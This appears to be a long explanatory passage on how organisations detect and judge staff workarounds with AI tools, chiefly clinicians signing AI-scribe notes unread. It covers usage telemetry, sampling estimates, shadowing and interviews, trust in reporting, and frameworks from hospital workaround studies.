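The researchers also found that people seemed to adopt a workaround when they individually needed it, rather than one person discovering it and the group taking it up. This contradicts earlier theories and fits poorly with the interns in Alter's review who handed a list of workarounds to their successors. Both patterns could be true of different workarounds. Few people need to be taught to sign a note without reading it, but an elaborate trick in awkward software may well have to be taught. The log also shows when each person began using a workaround,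 but not what they had heard about it from colleagues.

If individual need is the main driver, correcting the person who started a workaround will achieve little, because others will develop it on their own when they face the same obstacle. An investigator would learn more from what changed for each person shortly before they started using it, such as a fuller schedule or a new kind of patient. The finding covers ten workarounds in one hospital, so it justifies checking for this pattern but may not hold elsewhere.

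### What developers learn from conversations

A conversation with a general AI assistant has no fixed steps to compare against, so developers start by examining what people use the assistant for. Anthropic's tool for this, Clio, uses AI models to summarize conversations and group them by topic, so staff can see patterns across millions of conversations without reading them. Anthropic contrasts Clio with safety tests, which require someone to know in advance what to look for. In this respect, Clio resembles the 13 SWORD patterns that need no prior knowledge.

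The tool is now called Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies with it. They were research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Anthropic did this because, as it fairly points out, developers' usage studies reflect real use but often address questions chosen by the developer instead of by outside researchers.

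The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, samples conversations continuously, which makes it possible to track use by the hour. Earlier editions used samples from a single week. The share of personal conversations rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. A classifier labels what each conversation produces. Explanations are the most common result (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

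The finding most relevant to workarounds concerns blog posts and articles. The median conversation that produces one in Claude's chat or office products has 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Many people are evidently putting a programming tool to a new use, writing prose, and they hand over more of the job when they do. But the data can't show whether they read the result, since someone who sends one prompt may publish the article untouched or rewrite it extensively elsewhere.

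Users' occupations are also uncertain, because the analysis infers them from tasks. Anthropic checked this by surveying users and linking the answers of about 9,700 of them to samples of their sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude for things other than managing. Similarly, a receptionist who asks an assistant to interpret a blood test might appear in the data as a doctor, which would hide the mismatch between the user's job and the task. The survey isn't representative, since about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of employees in the United States.

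A newer Anthropic study, released in November 2026, compared use of Claude with what users consider important. It examined 207,049 sessions, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions in Claude and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, although researchers spend only an estimated 27.6% of their time on it. Yet the scientists surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. Counting sessions would show an organisation where people find an assistant convenient, which may not be where a mistake would do the most damage.

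Developers' studies are therefore best for finding new purposes on a large scale. They can also include conversations on personal accounts, which employers never see. But the developer doesn't know which uses each employer permits, and grouping conversations by topic tends to hide anything specific to one workplace. If one clinic's staff paste patient letters into an assistant to get round a broken template, their conversations will probably be lost in a large group about editing correspondence.

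### Usage telemetry inside organisations

Usage telemetry is the data that software automatically sends about how people use it, such as log-ins, sessions and requests. Organisations usually see it as a dashboard, and its figures depend on how terms such as "active user" are defined. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) describes Microsoft's Copilot Dashboard, which counts someone as an active user if they performed at least one intentional action in a supported application in the past 28 days. Someone who asked Copilot for a single summary in that period therefore counts the same as someone who has it draft every email.

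Microsoft also has a finer scale, which counts people as habitual users if they used Copilot in at least nine of the past twelve weeks, and as power users if they also average fifteen or more actions a week. These tiers record how often people use Copilot, so a recruiter who breaks company rules by screening CVs with it could be a power user, just like a colleague who uses it to draft interview invitations.

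Measures of time spent in AI tools suggest shallow use. Young cites figures from ActivTrak, a company that sells employee-monitoring software, in which 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or under 24 minutes in a 40-hour week. About 82% kept using AI from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% made it a consistent part of their work. But time spent in a tool is a doubtful measure of reliance, because a lawyer can get a paragraph that decides a case in three minutes, and an agent can work for hours after its user closes the window.

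Young proposes using the same data to place groups of staff on a five-stage scale, from noticing a tool to building it into their work, so that managers can see where adoption has stalled. Young measures teams, not individuals, partly because scoring people would damage the trust that honest data depends on. Young has published the thresholds so that others can test them, but has so far tried them only on simulated staff. The scale is also designed to show whether people use AI enough, so a team that has stopped checking its AI scribe's drafts might well reach the top stage.

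Newer products report on the content of the work as well as its volume. Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) announces reports that show an organisation what work its staff are doing with Claude and where, and surveys that collect feedback on it. Such a report could show that a recruitment team is comparing candidates, which a count of active users can't. It would still leave out anything staff do on a personal account or with an answer after copying it.

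Even simple totals can be revealing when compared with the time people have. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company's own economists, reports that interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees in August 2026. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They probably don't read it all. According to the paper, employees instead build tools that make the agents' work visible and monitor the process as a whole.

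A clinic can make the same comparison. Twenty drafts as long as those in Anderson and colleagues' test would take about 37 minutes to read. If the log shows that a clinician had drafts open for a total of ten minutes that day, the clinician read at most about a quarter of the text. This gives an upper limit on how much was read without anyone having to judge the notes, but it doesn't identify which drafts went unread.

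### Estimating how many notes went unread

To find out how common a workaround is, not just whether it exists, the investigator also has to look at cases the search didn't flag. The SWORD study examined only the top of each ranking, so it couldn't measure how many workarounds were ranked lower.

Suppose a clinic has 10,000 signed notes from its AI scribe, and a rule flags 1,200 of them because the clinician signed too soon after opening the draft. The investigator randomly samples 100 flagged notes and 200 unflagged ones and finds out whether the clinician had read each one, for example by asking the same day.

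| | Notes | Checked | Unread in sample | Estimated unread | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 720 | ± 115 |
| Not flagged | 8,800 | 200 | 10 (5%) | 440 | ± 266 |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | | 1,160 (11.6%) | ± 290 |

Multiplying each group's size by the unread share in its sample gives an estimated 720 unread notes among the 1,200 flagged (1,200 × 0.60) and 440 among the 8,800 unflagged (8,800 × 0.05). About 11.6% of all notes therefore went unread. The rule is right 60% of the time when it flags a note, and it catches 720 of the 1,160 unread notes, or 62%.

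An investigator who checked only the flagged notes would have reported 720 cases and missed another 440, more than a third of the total. One who just counted flags would have reported 1,200, which is close to the true total of 1,160 because the 480 notes the rule wrongly flags nearly offset the 440 it misses. If the scribe's drafts became shorter, more staff who did read them would finish quickly, the number of flags would rise, and the clinic might wrongly conclude that they had become careless.

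The margins show how far off each estimate could be because of chance in sampling. For each group, the margin is 1.96 × N × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where N is the number of notes in the group, p the unread share in the sample and n the number checked. The margin for the total is smaller than the sum of the two because the errors are independent and may partly offset each other. The true total is plausibly between about 870 and 1,450.

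The unflagged notes account for 84% of this uncertainty, measured as variance (the square of the standard error), although the investigator checked twice as many unflagged notes as flagged ones. Each unread note in the flagged sample stands for 12 notes (1,200 ÷ 100), but each one in the unflagged sample stands for 44 (8,800 ÷ 200). Finding four more unread notes would therefore add 48 to the estimated total if they were in the flagged sample and 176 if they were in the unflagged sample. Within the margin of error for the unflagged notes, the rule could be catching anywhere from about half to four-fifths of unread notes.

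Any extra effort should therefore go into the unflagged notes. Checking another 200 of them would narrow the total margin from ± 290 to about ± 220, while checking another 200 flagged notes would narrow it only to about ± 274. Most people would check more flagged notes instead, because reading notes that the rule has passed feels like a waste of time.

The calculation assumes that each note is an independent draw. If a few clinicians account for most of the unread notes, the result will depend heavily on whose notes are sampled, and the true margin of error will be wider than calculated. The investigator should spread the sample across clinicians and, if there are enough notes, report the results by clinician group or session length.

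Mistakes in checking whether notes were read matter more than this arithmetic, and they have the largest effect among the unflagged notes. If the investigator wrongly marked as unread just 2% of the unflagged notes that clinicians had read, the estimate would rise by about 170 notes. If embarrassed clinicians claimed to have read notes that they hadn't, the estimate would be too low by an unknown amount, and a larger sample wouldn't correct it.

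## Watching and asking people at work

The estimate of unread notes depended on clinicians saying, the same day, whether they had read each one. Some won't remember and others would rather not say. An investigator who sits in the clinic can see whether clinicians read the notes, as well as the phone calls, paper notes and glances at a colleague's screen that no log records. But watching takes far more time per case than searching a log. Two studies of medical AI that predate the current assistants show what observation can add.

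### Thai eye clinics and an American emergency department

Google built an AI system to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. In Thailand, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, a process that could take up to ten weeks. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system was more than 90% accurate and could in principle answer within ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed the nurses who used it at 11 clinics over eight months.

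The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients with a rejected image were told to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected pictures to get them accepted. Slow internet connections also held up the queue, and one nurse said the clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

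A test of accuracy on good scans could not have revealed these problems, because they came from the clinics' lighting, connections and workload. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed the study's procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone made a referral. This remedy did not require a better model. The researchers worked for Google, which had an interest in the product, so their unflattering findings are more credible.

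The second study followed Sepsis Watch, an app that scored emergency patients at Duke University Hospital every hour for their risk of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within days. A rapid response nurse was meant to watch the app and phone the emergency doctor in charge about high-risk patients. Nurses at Duke did not normally phone senior doctors to suggest a diagnosis, and many had never met the doctors they were supposed to call. Hao, in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, reports that the nurses decided to make one call a day about several patients at once, when the doctors were least busy.

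Sepsis can develop within hours, so waiting for a quiet moment to call a doctor could delay treatment for some patients, but an irritated doctor might ignore a call at a bad time. Elish and Watkins (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, call the way nurses handle these calls repair work, which organisations often overlook and undervalue. The app could record that a nurse had seen a high score, but not how the nurse persuaded the doctor to act on it.

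Royer's (2020) summary of the report notes that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the nurses' calls had improved care more than the app's alerts had, by reminding doctors about sepsis. Fieldwork can't answer that question, which would require a trial with calls but no app. But a hospital that bought the app without asking its nurses to make the calls might be disappointed.

### Choosing sites, shifts and people

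What an observer sees at one well-run clinic on a Tuesday morning may not hold for other clinics or other times. Lighting varied among the Thai clinics, so a visit to just one could have given a misleading idea of how many images the system would reject. In *Exploring Workarounds Related to Electronic Health Record System Usage*, Blijleven, Koelemeijer and Jaspers (2017) chose three settings in a Dutch university hospital where they expected different workarounds: offices where staff prepared for appointments, the appointments themselves, and wards. For an AI scribe, the equivalent might be a routine clinic, a telephone clinic and an overbooked session at the end of the day.

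The investigator should choose the shifts, preferably at random, because supervisors tend to suggest days when things go smoothly. In the Dutch barcode study, observers randomly picked at least three medication rounds every day and tried to watch as many different nurses as possible. Workarounds were much more common in the evening, so observers who came only in the mornings would have seen far fewer of them.

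The choice of participants is just as important. Blijleven and colleagues included only staff who had finished the training and had used the record system since its launch. Such people know the system well, but newcomers and agency staff may have learnt it from colleagues instead of in training. *Controlling Context* (2025), a study at a chip manufacturer, searched usage records for engineers whose AI tools had produced more than 500,000 tokens in 30 days. This is an efficient way to find people with a lot to say, but it leaves out those who tried the tools and gave up, who may know most about the obstacles. Where staff have a usage target, it may also select people who inflate their usage to meet it.

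Some workplaces will refuse to let observers in, and those that agree may be more confident of their practice than those that don't. In *Medication errors observed in 36 health care facilities* (Barker, Flynn and colleagues, 2002), 26 institutions declined. An employer can insist on visiting its own sites, but staff who had no say may be less open.

### Shadowing and disguised observation

In shadowing, the observer follows one person through their work and takes notes. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) shadowed five family doctors in the Toronto area who used AI scribes. Two researchers spent up to four hours with each doctor, from when a patient came in until the doctor had finished the paperwork. Their form covered the type of appointment, how the doctor had set up the scribe, what people said and did, where the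 doctor looked, and what the doctor entered afterwards.

The researchers needed approval from each clinic, which involved varying amounts of paperwork and training, and agreement from each patient. They left if the doctor decided not to use the scribe for a particular patient, so they couldn't watch those visits and had to ask about them later. An employer running its own study could at least have the observer count such visits.

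Observation is disguised when staff know that someone is with them but not what the person is looking for. The purpose is to stop people from adjusting the very behaviour under study. How much the researchers conceal varies a lot:

- In *Evaluation of drug administration errors in a teaching hospital*, a Paris study, nurses heard that a pharmacist was evaluating how they gave drugs in order to improve the process. This was true but didn't mention errors. Each nurse gave written consent and could refuse.
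- In the Dutch barcode study, the observer was supposedly there to monitor how well the system for distributing drugs was working.
- In *How to get over with medication errors underestimation*, a study of bone marrow transplant wards in Tehran, nurses heard that the research was about the side effects of intravenous drugs. In fact the researchers were counting errors.

The Paris version seems the best model for an employer. An outside researcher who uses a false story may never return to the ward, but an employer has to keep working with the same people, who will probably find out and be less forthcoming next time. An investigator studying an AI scribe could say that the visit is about how the scribe fits into a busy clinic, without mentioning unread drafts.

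Observers also need training. Van der Veen and colleagues had their observers study observation techniques, practise in a hospital outside the study, and score at least eight out of ten in an exam. The observers then spent a supervised week on the wards, and the team discarded that week's data. The Paris study used a single observer to avoid differences between observers, but this left no way to tell what that observer habitually missed. Having two people watch a few of the same sessions would show how far they agree.

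The team should decide beforehand when an observer will speak up. The Dutch observers had to intervene if they saw a potentially serious error, and the observation still counted. Blijleven and colleagues planned to intervene only if they saw a serious and direct threat, and to ask first why the person was using the workaround. Asking first may give a better explanation, but it is hard to justify if the patient is about to swallow the wrong tablet. With a scribe there is usually more time. If a doctor tells a patient to stop a drug and then signs a note that continues it, the observer can mention it before the patient leaves.

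### Comparing what happened with the written rules

Observers who judge each action on the spot tend to record what looks wrong and ignore what looks normal, so it is better to write down everything relevant and compare it with the rules later. The Dutch observers studied each ward's written procedures before they started. After each round, the team compared the observer's notes with those procedures and with a printout of what the doctor had prescribed.

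Take Visit 311, the invented example in which the log had a letter going out five minutes before the signature and no entry for opening the draft. An observer in the room might have noted this:

| Time | What the observer saw | Written rule | Question for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:16 | Dr A types the drug change into a letter template and sends it | Sign the note before sending letters | Why did the letter go first? |
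| 09:17 | The pharmacy phones and Dr A talks for two minutes | None | How often does this happen? |
| 09:19 | Dr A reads the whole draft on a phone | Read the draft before signing | Why on the phone? |
| 09:21 | Dr A signs the note on the computer | Sign after reading | Was anything missing from the draft? |

Dr A might explain that the patient was going straight to the family doctor, and that the scribe opens faster on the phone than on the clinic's old computer. The log had suggested two departures from the intended use, an early letter and an unread draft. The visit would confirm the first and give a reason for it, but show that Dr A had read the draft on the phone. It would also show that the log doesn't record reading on phones, which could affect every estimate based on it.

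### Interviews beside the work

The questions in the last column are more useful if the investigator asks them soon after a visit and about that particular visit. After each shadowing session, Huang and colleagues interviewed the doctor for half an hour, asking them to explain specific edits or to say whether something they had said aloud was their usual practice. The other 12 doctors in the study couldn't or wouldn't have observers, so they shared their screens and talked through a typical visit, using a test patient's record where possible. Because the researchers had not seen these doctors at work, they also asked about things like pausing the scribe or forgetting to turn it on.

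Demonstrations are useful but selective. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, invited people to show their past prompts and the results. What they showed depended on how comfortable they felt, where they were and which device they had with them, so the researchers treated the demonstrations as background rather than as systematic evidence.

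Interviews alone work worst for practices so routine that nobody thinks to mention them. A clinician who has pasted the same paragraph into referral forms for a year may sincerely say that they use the scribe as instructed, just as some of the Australian nurses whom Debono and colleagues had watched denied using workarounds. Interviewers will probably learn more by asking "What would you show a new colleague on their first day?" than "Do you use workarounds?", and by talking to people who have recently joined, since they still notice what is odd. Observers can also stop noticing workarounds, such as a barcode taped to a doorjamb, after a few weeks on a ward.

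The Hawthorne effect occurs when people change their behaviour because someone is watching. The review *Intravenous Medication Administration Errors in Hospitalised Patients* warns that it may make error rates look lower than they are. To reduce the effect, Blijleven and colleagues planned to stand well back, leave a small camera running in a fixed position, promise that nobody outside the team would see the data, and explain what staff could gain from a better system. They also planned to stress that they were observing the record system, not the person, which is only partly true because the study was about how people used the system.

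None of these steps is certain to work, but being watched doesn't eliminate workarounds. The Dutch team had assumed for planning purposes that nurses would use workarounds in 8% of administrations, but observers saw them in 63%. The true figure may have been even higher. It is reasonable to treat an observed rate as a minimum unless staff have a reason to exaggerate their difficulties.

### What field studies of AI assistants have found

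The Toronto study is a good test of what watching and asking people can add to log data. Huang and colleagues found several practices that logs could easily misrepresent.

Some doctors used their AI scribe after the patient had left. One typed an instruction to add that the patient had "very significant health anxiety". Others, whose scribe couldn't handle a consultation in another language, dictated a summary in English afterwards. An investigator looking for drafts with content nobody mentioned in the visit, or for recordings with only one voice, would flag both cases, although the first doctor was correcting the record and the others had no better option.

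Doctors also changed how they spoke so that the microphone would pick up what they needed. When a patient said "it hurts here", one doctor would reply by naming the exact part of the knee. Others described an examination aloud as they did it, which may have helped patients understand it. But doctors would not say some things in front of a patient. One told a woman that a lump needed investigating and later added privately that it was large, fixed to the chest and concerning. If that doctor had been called away and signed the draft unchanged, it would have lacked the most important finding even though the transcript was accurate.

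One doctor spent two to five minutes of a 10-to-15-minute visit explaining the AI scribe to new patients. Some doctors left it off at sensitive first appointments without mentioning it. A clinic may therefore have very few refusals because its doctors ask only the patients they expect to agree.

Doctors who noticed during a visit that the draft would need correcting had to remember the correction until they had time to make it. One wasn't sure whether that would be between patients or at the end of the day, or whether they would still remember. Five of the 17 also found that they recalled patients less well when the scribe wrote the notes. If that is common, doctors are losing some of the memory they need to check the drafts.

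These findings come mostly from the interviews, and the study can't show how often each practice happened. Fourteen of the doctors were satisfied with their scribe. The fieldwork took place in autumn 2024, and the products have changed since then. The researchers expect transcription errors to matter less as models improve, but audio still can't capture gestures, such as a patient pointing.

Studies of general assistants at work have relied more on interviews. *Context Collapse* (2026), for example, interviewed 15 professionals recruited through a user-research website. One exception is Klenk's master's thesis, *Enacting Large Language Models at Work* (2026), which followed seven employees of a small German electronics manufacturer through two rounds of shadowing and interviews. The employees tended to define a task themselves, give part of it to the AI, then check and refine the result.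 Visiting twice let Klenk watch habits form, such as settled ways of writing prompts. Because the employees had agreed to be followed, they may well have checked the AI's work more carefully than usual.

*Configuration Work* (2025) brought workers into a studio as fellow investigators because its researchers expected workers to hide or play down their AI use. Several participants confirmed that people at their workplaces censored themselves. In the studio, participants followed a procedure that put their usual practices under strain, to make the part played by AI easier to see. Workers are probably more candid in this setting than in an interview with their boss nearby, but the researchers don't see the work with its usual interruptions.

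### Trust and surveillance

People have good reason to keep quiet about workarounds because, as Blijleven and colleagues point out, describing one in an interview means admitting they ignored the guidelines. Staff are likely to be franker if they believe they will face no consequences, and less frank with each sign that someone is tracking their violations.

Ekandjo's *Beyond the hype* describes how monitoring workers can distort the data it collects. Ekandjo interviewed New Zealand workers and had them keep journals about Microsoft Viva Insights, an assistant that analyses work habits and invites people to record their mood by choosing a face. Workers were "always suspicious" because they didn't know who was reading their data. They chose the smiling faces but worried about choosing the frowning ones, so an employer that looked at the totals might conclude that its staff were happy.

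Three ways of learning about workarounds ask for different amounts of trust:

| Method | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reporting | Practices nobody would admit to by name | How common they are, and the details | Reports that nobody can check |
| Blame-free review, in which a team discusses real cases without discipline | Why people do it, and what would help | Anything people won't say in front of colleagues | A broken promise ends it |
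| Named audit of individuals' records | What particular people did in the system | Anything outside the system, and the reasons | Staff move the practice to where it leaves no record |

Reports of any kind miss most of what happens. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* found 2,194 medication errors in the records of 31 patients at a state psychiatric hospital, where staff had reported nine. The National Academies' *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) cites a comparison in which chart reviews found 65% of drug-caused injuries, automated searches 45% and voluntary reports 4%. It attributes low reporting to fear of punishment, lack of time and the belief that nothing will come of it. A reporting system that doesn't punish people helps, but it still undercounts.

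Errors go unreported partly because of fear, but also because people can only report the errors they know about, as the review *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* points out. A clinician who signs an incorrect note without reading it can't report the error, even if they feel safe doing so. They could report that they don't have time to read the notes, so a form for reporting problems with an AI assistant should ask about skipped steps as well as errors.

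Anonymity also makes reports harder to use. *Using Positive Deviance to reduce medication errors in a tertiary care hospital* describes a Brazilian hospital that credits its simple, anonymous and non-punitive system with encouraging reports, but can't confirm them afterwards. The hospital partly addresses this by investigating doubtful reports of more serious errors on the spot. An anonymous report that "people on our team paste patient letters into a chatbot" is enough reason to visit the team, but not to discipline anyone.

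Blame-free review is probably the best of the three methods for finding out why a workaround exists, because people can correct each other and someone can ask follow-up questions. It depends on a promise that what people say won't be used against them, and an employer can promise less than a university can. Researchers may keep everything within their team, but a hospital that learns a patient was given the wrong drug has to act. An employer should therefore say at the start what it will not overlook, such as fraud or deliberate harm, and keep its word about the rest. Leaving line managers out of the room is a simple precaution.

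Audits that name individuals are appropriate when there is already reason to suspect misconduct. Using them routinely to search for workarounds gives people a reason to prefer workarounds that look normal in the log, such as scanning a spare barcode. If an organisation wants both frank conversations and individual audits, different people should run them, and staff should know which one they are taking part in.

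### Long studies and short visits

Published studies give a rough idea of the cost:

| Study | Scale | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 17 family doctors | 5 shadowed for up to 4 hours and interviewed for 30 minutes; 12 interviewed for 90 minutes |
| Blijleven and colleagues (planned) | About 42 hospital staff | 5 to 10 hours each |
| Van der Veen and colleagues | 272 nurses in four hospitals | At least 21 medication rounds a week |
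| Barker and colleagues | 36 institutions | 1 to 4 days each; about 50 doses per unit |
| Beede and colleagues | 11 clinics | Regular visits over eight months |
| Xia and colleagues | 19 office workers | 50 to 60 minutes each, online |

Payments to participants are a small part of the cost. Xia and colleagues paid £13 an hour, or about £250 for all 19 people, and the Toronto doctors received 100 Canadian dollars each. Researchers' time costs far more. Two people attended every session in Toronto, for a total of about 80 hours, and the Dutch record study planned for roughly 250 to 315 hours with staff. Both figures exclude arranging access, travelling, transcribing and analysing, which can easily take longer than the visits.

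A short round of visits is enough to find out whether a common practice exists. Suppose clinicians sign one note in ten without reading it. An observer who watches 20 visits has an 88% chance of seeing this at least once, because the chance of missing it every time is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If they do it with one note in a hundred, the chance of seeing it in 20 visits is only 18%, and the observer would need about 300 visits for a 95% chance. As with sampling notes, observers should spread the visits across people, for example by watching five with each of four clinicians instead of 20 with one.

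Seeing no workarounds in 20 visits doesn't prove much. Even if clinicians left 14% of notes unread, there would be about a 5% chance that they read every note in a day of 20 visits. To measure how often a practice occurs, or whether it goes with more errors, an organisation needs a sample closer in size to that of the Dutch barcode study, which planned to observe 1,500 doses per hospital.

Most organisations could sensibly start with two days at each of three or four contrasting sites, with a short conversation after each session. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) drew on only about 15 hours of observation and 20 hours of interviews, before Sepsis Watch was in routine use, but this was enough to learn that clinicians worried about getting too many alerts. Nurses had dismissed 63% of the alerts from an earlier warning system at the hospital.

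Longer fieldwork is worth paying for when a wrong output could seriously hurt someone and the logs can't show whether anyone checks it. It is also worth paying for when the organisation is about to extend an assistant to many more sites, or when short visits and logs give conflicting evidence that nobody can explain. It is probably unnecessary for an assistant that drafts invitations to staff parties.

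## Judging a workaround and deciding what to change

Suppose an investigator has confirmed that clinicians in one clinic leave 30% of their AI scribe's notes unread. The manager may call this misconduct, the clinicians may call it the only way to finish on time, and the vendor may conclude that the drafts are too long. Debono and colleagues found a similar range of labels in nursing research, where such behaviour is called violation, shortcut, improvisation or problem solving. Each label suggests a remedy, so someone who picks a label too early may choose a remedy before finding out what the practice does.

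### Violation, repair or signal

Bianchi and Ghirotto (2021), in *Nurses’ perspectives on workarounds in clinical practice*, define a workaround as a violation of an organisation's procedures or rules that may prevent harm. The best argument for this view is that a safeguard is inconvenient every day, while the harm it prevents is rare. A nurse who skips a check will usually see no harm result, so personal experience is a poor guide to the check's value.

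Tucker, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *When do workarounds help or hurt patient outcomes?*, describe a laboratory experiment in which nurses had to give a simulated patient eight units of insulin. The syringes at hand had the wrong scale, so the nurses could either walk to a distant store for the right one or convert the dose. In one set of conditions, about a quarter converted it, and eight of them miscalculated and gave 80 units. Others gave no insulin, which brought the error rate to 14%, so avoiding the workaround didn't guarantee that the patient got the drug.

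On the opposing view, a workaround is a repair, because procedures cover only the situations their writers foresaw and staff have to deal with the rest. Clark, Lawton and colleagues (2024), in *Do healthcare professionals work around safety standards, and should we be worried?*, reviewed 27 papers on the subject and found organisational causes in 25 of them, including heavy workloads, missing equipment and contradictory rules. In one paper, pharmacists dispensed a controlled drug past its expiry date because a dying patient needed it urgently.

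Six of the 27 papers presented the workarounds as mainly good for patients and four as mainly bad, which is a thin margin. The reviewers also included only papers that took a "Safety-II" perspective, which treats safety as people's ability to succeed under changing conditions, and such papers are likely to present workarounds favorably. The effects they reported were perceived, not measured. The review is good evidence that staff have real reasons for their workarounds, but weak evidence that patients benefit.

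A workaround can also point to a flaw in the design, whether it helps or harms. *Designed for Workarounds*, a study of two hospitals, reports that frontline staff spend at least 10% of their time working around missing information, supplies or equipment. A nurse who borrows a pump from another ward every morning solves the immediate problem, but whoever buys the pumps may never learn of the shortage. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, a publication on medical safety, therefore encourages staff to report workarounds that prevented harm as well as those that caused it. Reporting doesn't settle what staff should do until somebody fixes the design, and it achieves little if nobody reads the reports.

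The best evidence for choosing between these views comes from Tucker and colleagues' own study. They asked more than 4,000 hospital nurses how often they used workarounds and encountered operational failures, such as out-of-stock supplies. They then matched the answers with 21,965 patient assessments from 262 units in 56 hospitals, which recorded pressure injuries (sores from lying in one position for too long).

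Units with more workarounds did not have clearly more injuries overall. But where failures were rare, an increase of one standard deviation in workarounds went with about a 50% higher risk of injury. Where failures were common, more workarounds went with slightly fewer injuries, though chance could easily explain this. The pattern was the same for workarounds that break safety rules to save time, such as using another patient's medication. Borrowing supplies from another unit had no clear link with injuries.

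This supports the violation view on wards where the official system works. On wards where it often fails, the only support for the repair view is that workarounds did no detectable harm. The study is correlational, and lax management might cause both workarounds and injuries. Still, it suggests a useful order of questions about an AI scribe. If the drafts are short and accurate and clinicians have time to read them, signing them unread is hard to defend. Otherwise, the clinic should probably examine the drafts and the schedule before it examines the clinicians' conduct.

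### Analysing a workaround step by step

For *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* (2017), Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues recorded 47 staff at a Dutch university hospital for about 200 hours. They analysed why people used each workaround, whom it affected, and what it did to safety, effectiveness and efficiency.

They identified 15 causes and sorted them by the part of the work they came from, because this points to the remedy:

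| Where the cause lies | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| People | A physician doesn't know how to sign a treatment plan | Training |
| Technology | The standard template needs endless scrolling | Redesign the software |
| Tasks | A physician can't examine a patient and type at once | Redesign the task |
| Organisation | The system demands details that nobody knows | Review the policy |

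The apparent cause of a workaround may not be the real one. A physician wanted to prescribe 3.75 mg of prednisone a day, or one and a half tablets, but the system offered only 2.5 mg or 5 mg. The physician ordered 2.5 mg, typed the real dose in several text fields, and was "one hundred percent sure" that this would eventually cause an error. The hospital had deliberately tied the list of doses to its pharmacy's stock, so although the problem looked like a software fault, complaining to the software company would have achieved nothing. Earlier researchers had attributed copying and pasting to efficiency, but the Dutch clinicians copied mainly because the standard template was awkward.

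The next step is to establish whether the consequences fall on the patient, other staff, the whole organisation, or only the person who uses the workaround. Some staff typed important information into a field meant for discharge criteria because that field appeared on the first screen colleagues saw. When the patient came back and someone entered the actual criteria, the information vanished, and the person who had typed it had no reason to notice.

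Finally, the researchers judged whether each workaround made care safer, more effective (accurate, complete and worthwhile for the patient) and more efficient. Few workarounds were good or bad on every count:

| Workaround | Who is affected | Safety | Effectiveness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not renewing a do-not-resuscitate order at each readmission | Patients, staff, organisation | Worse | Worse | Better |
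| Asking a colleague to check a draft order | Patients, staff | Better | No clear change | Worse |
| Noting keywords on paper during a visit and typing them up later | Patients, staff | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Skipping irrelevant fields, such as a toddler's smoking history | Staff | No clear change | No clear change | Better |

When clinicians sign AI-drafted notes without reading them, the cause might be long drafts (technology) or an overfull schedule (organisation). Patients bear most of the risk, along with colleagues who rely on the note. Safety and effectiveness get worse. Efficiency improves for the clinician, but some of the time saved is lost when a pharmacist has to phone about a puzzling dose.

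The judgements in the table describe possible effects, not measured harm. The researchers based them on the recordings and interviews, and consulted other experts when they were unsure. "Worse" covers anything from a small nuisance to a death.

*Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers, 2022) revised the framework and checked it against 62 studies. It extended the list of causes to 22, including lack of trust in the system and actions the system forces on users. It also added effects on privacy and security, data quality, money, legal compliance and workload. An investigator should also record whether a workaround is avoidable, routine, shared, approved by management, and likely to lead to others.

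The revision recommends scoring each effect and counting how many patients, staff and units it touches, but it has no method for ranking workarounds, and nobody had yet tested it in practice. Teams at the hospital in the 2017 study used a simpler rule. They first fixed workarounds that affected patients or could make care less safe. They kept those that affected patients and could make care safer, and built them into the official process if possible.

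### Why some workarounds last

Workarounds that come from not knowing the software tend to fade. They were the most common type in the first months of Blijleven and colleagues' observations and became rarer as staff learnt the system. The workarounds that remained had more to do with what the system allowed people to do.

Boonstra and colleagues give two main reasons why the 11 workarounds they studied had lasted two years. One is professional autonomy. Doctors are responsible for their patients, so they may prescribe by telephone and update the record later. The other is that the system can obstruct established work practices when its supplier won't support the changes needed to fix this. Reminders and refresher courses are unlikely to remove either cause.

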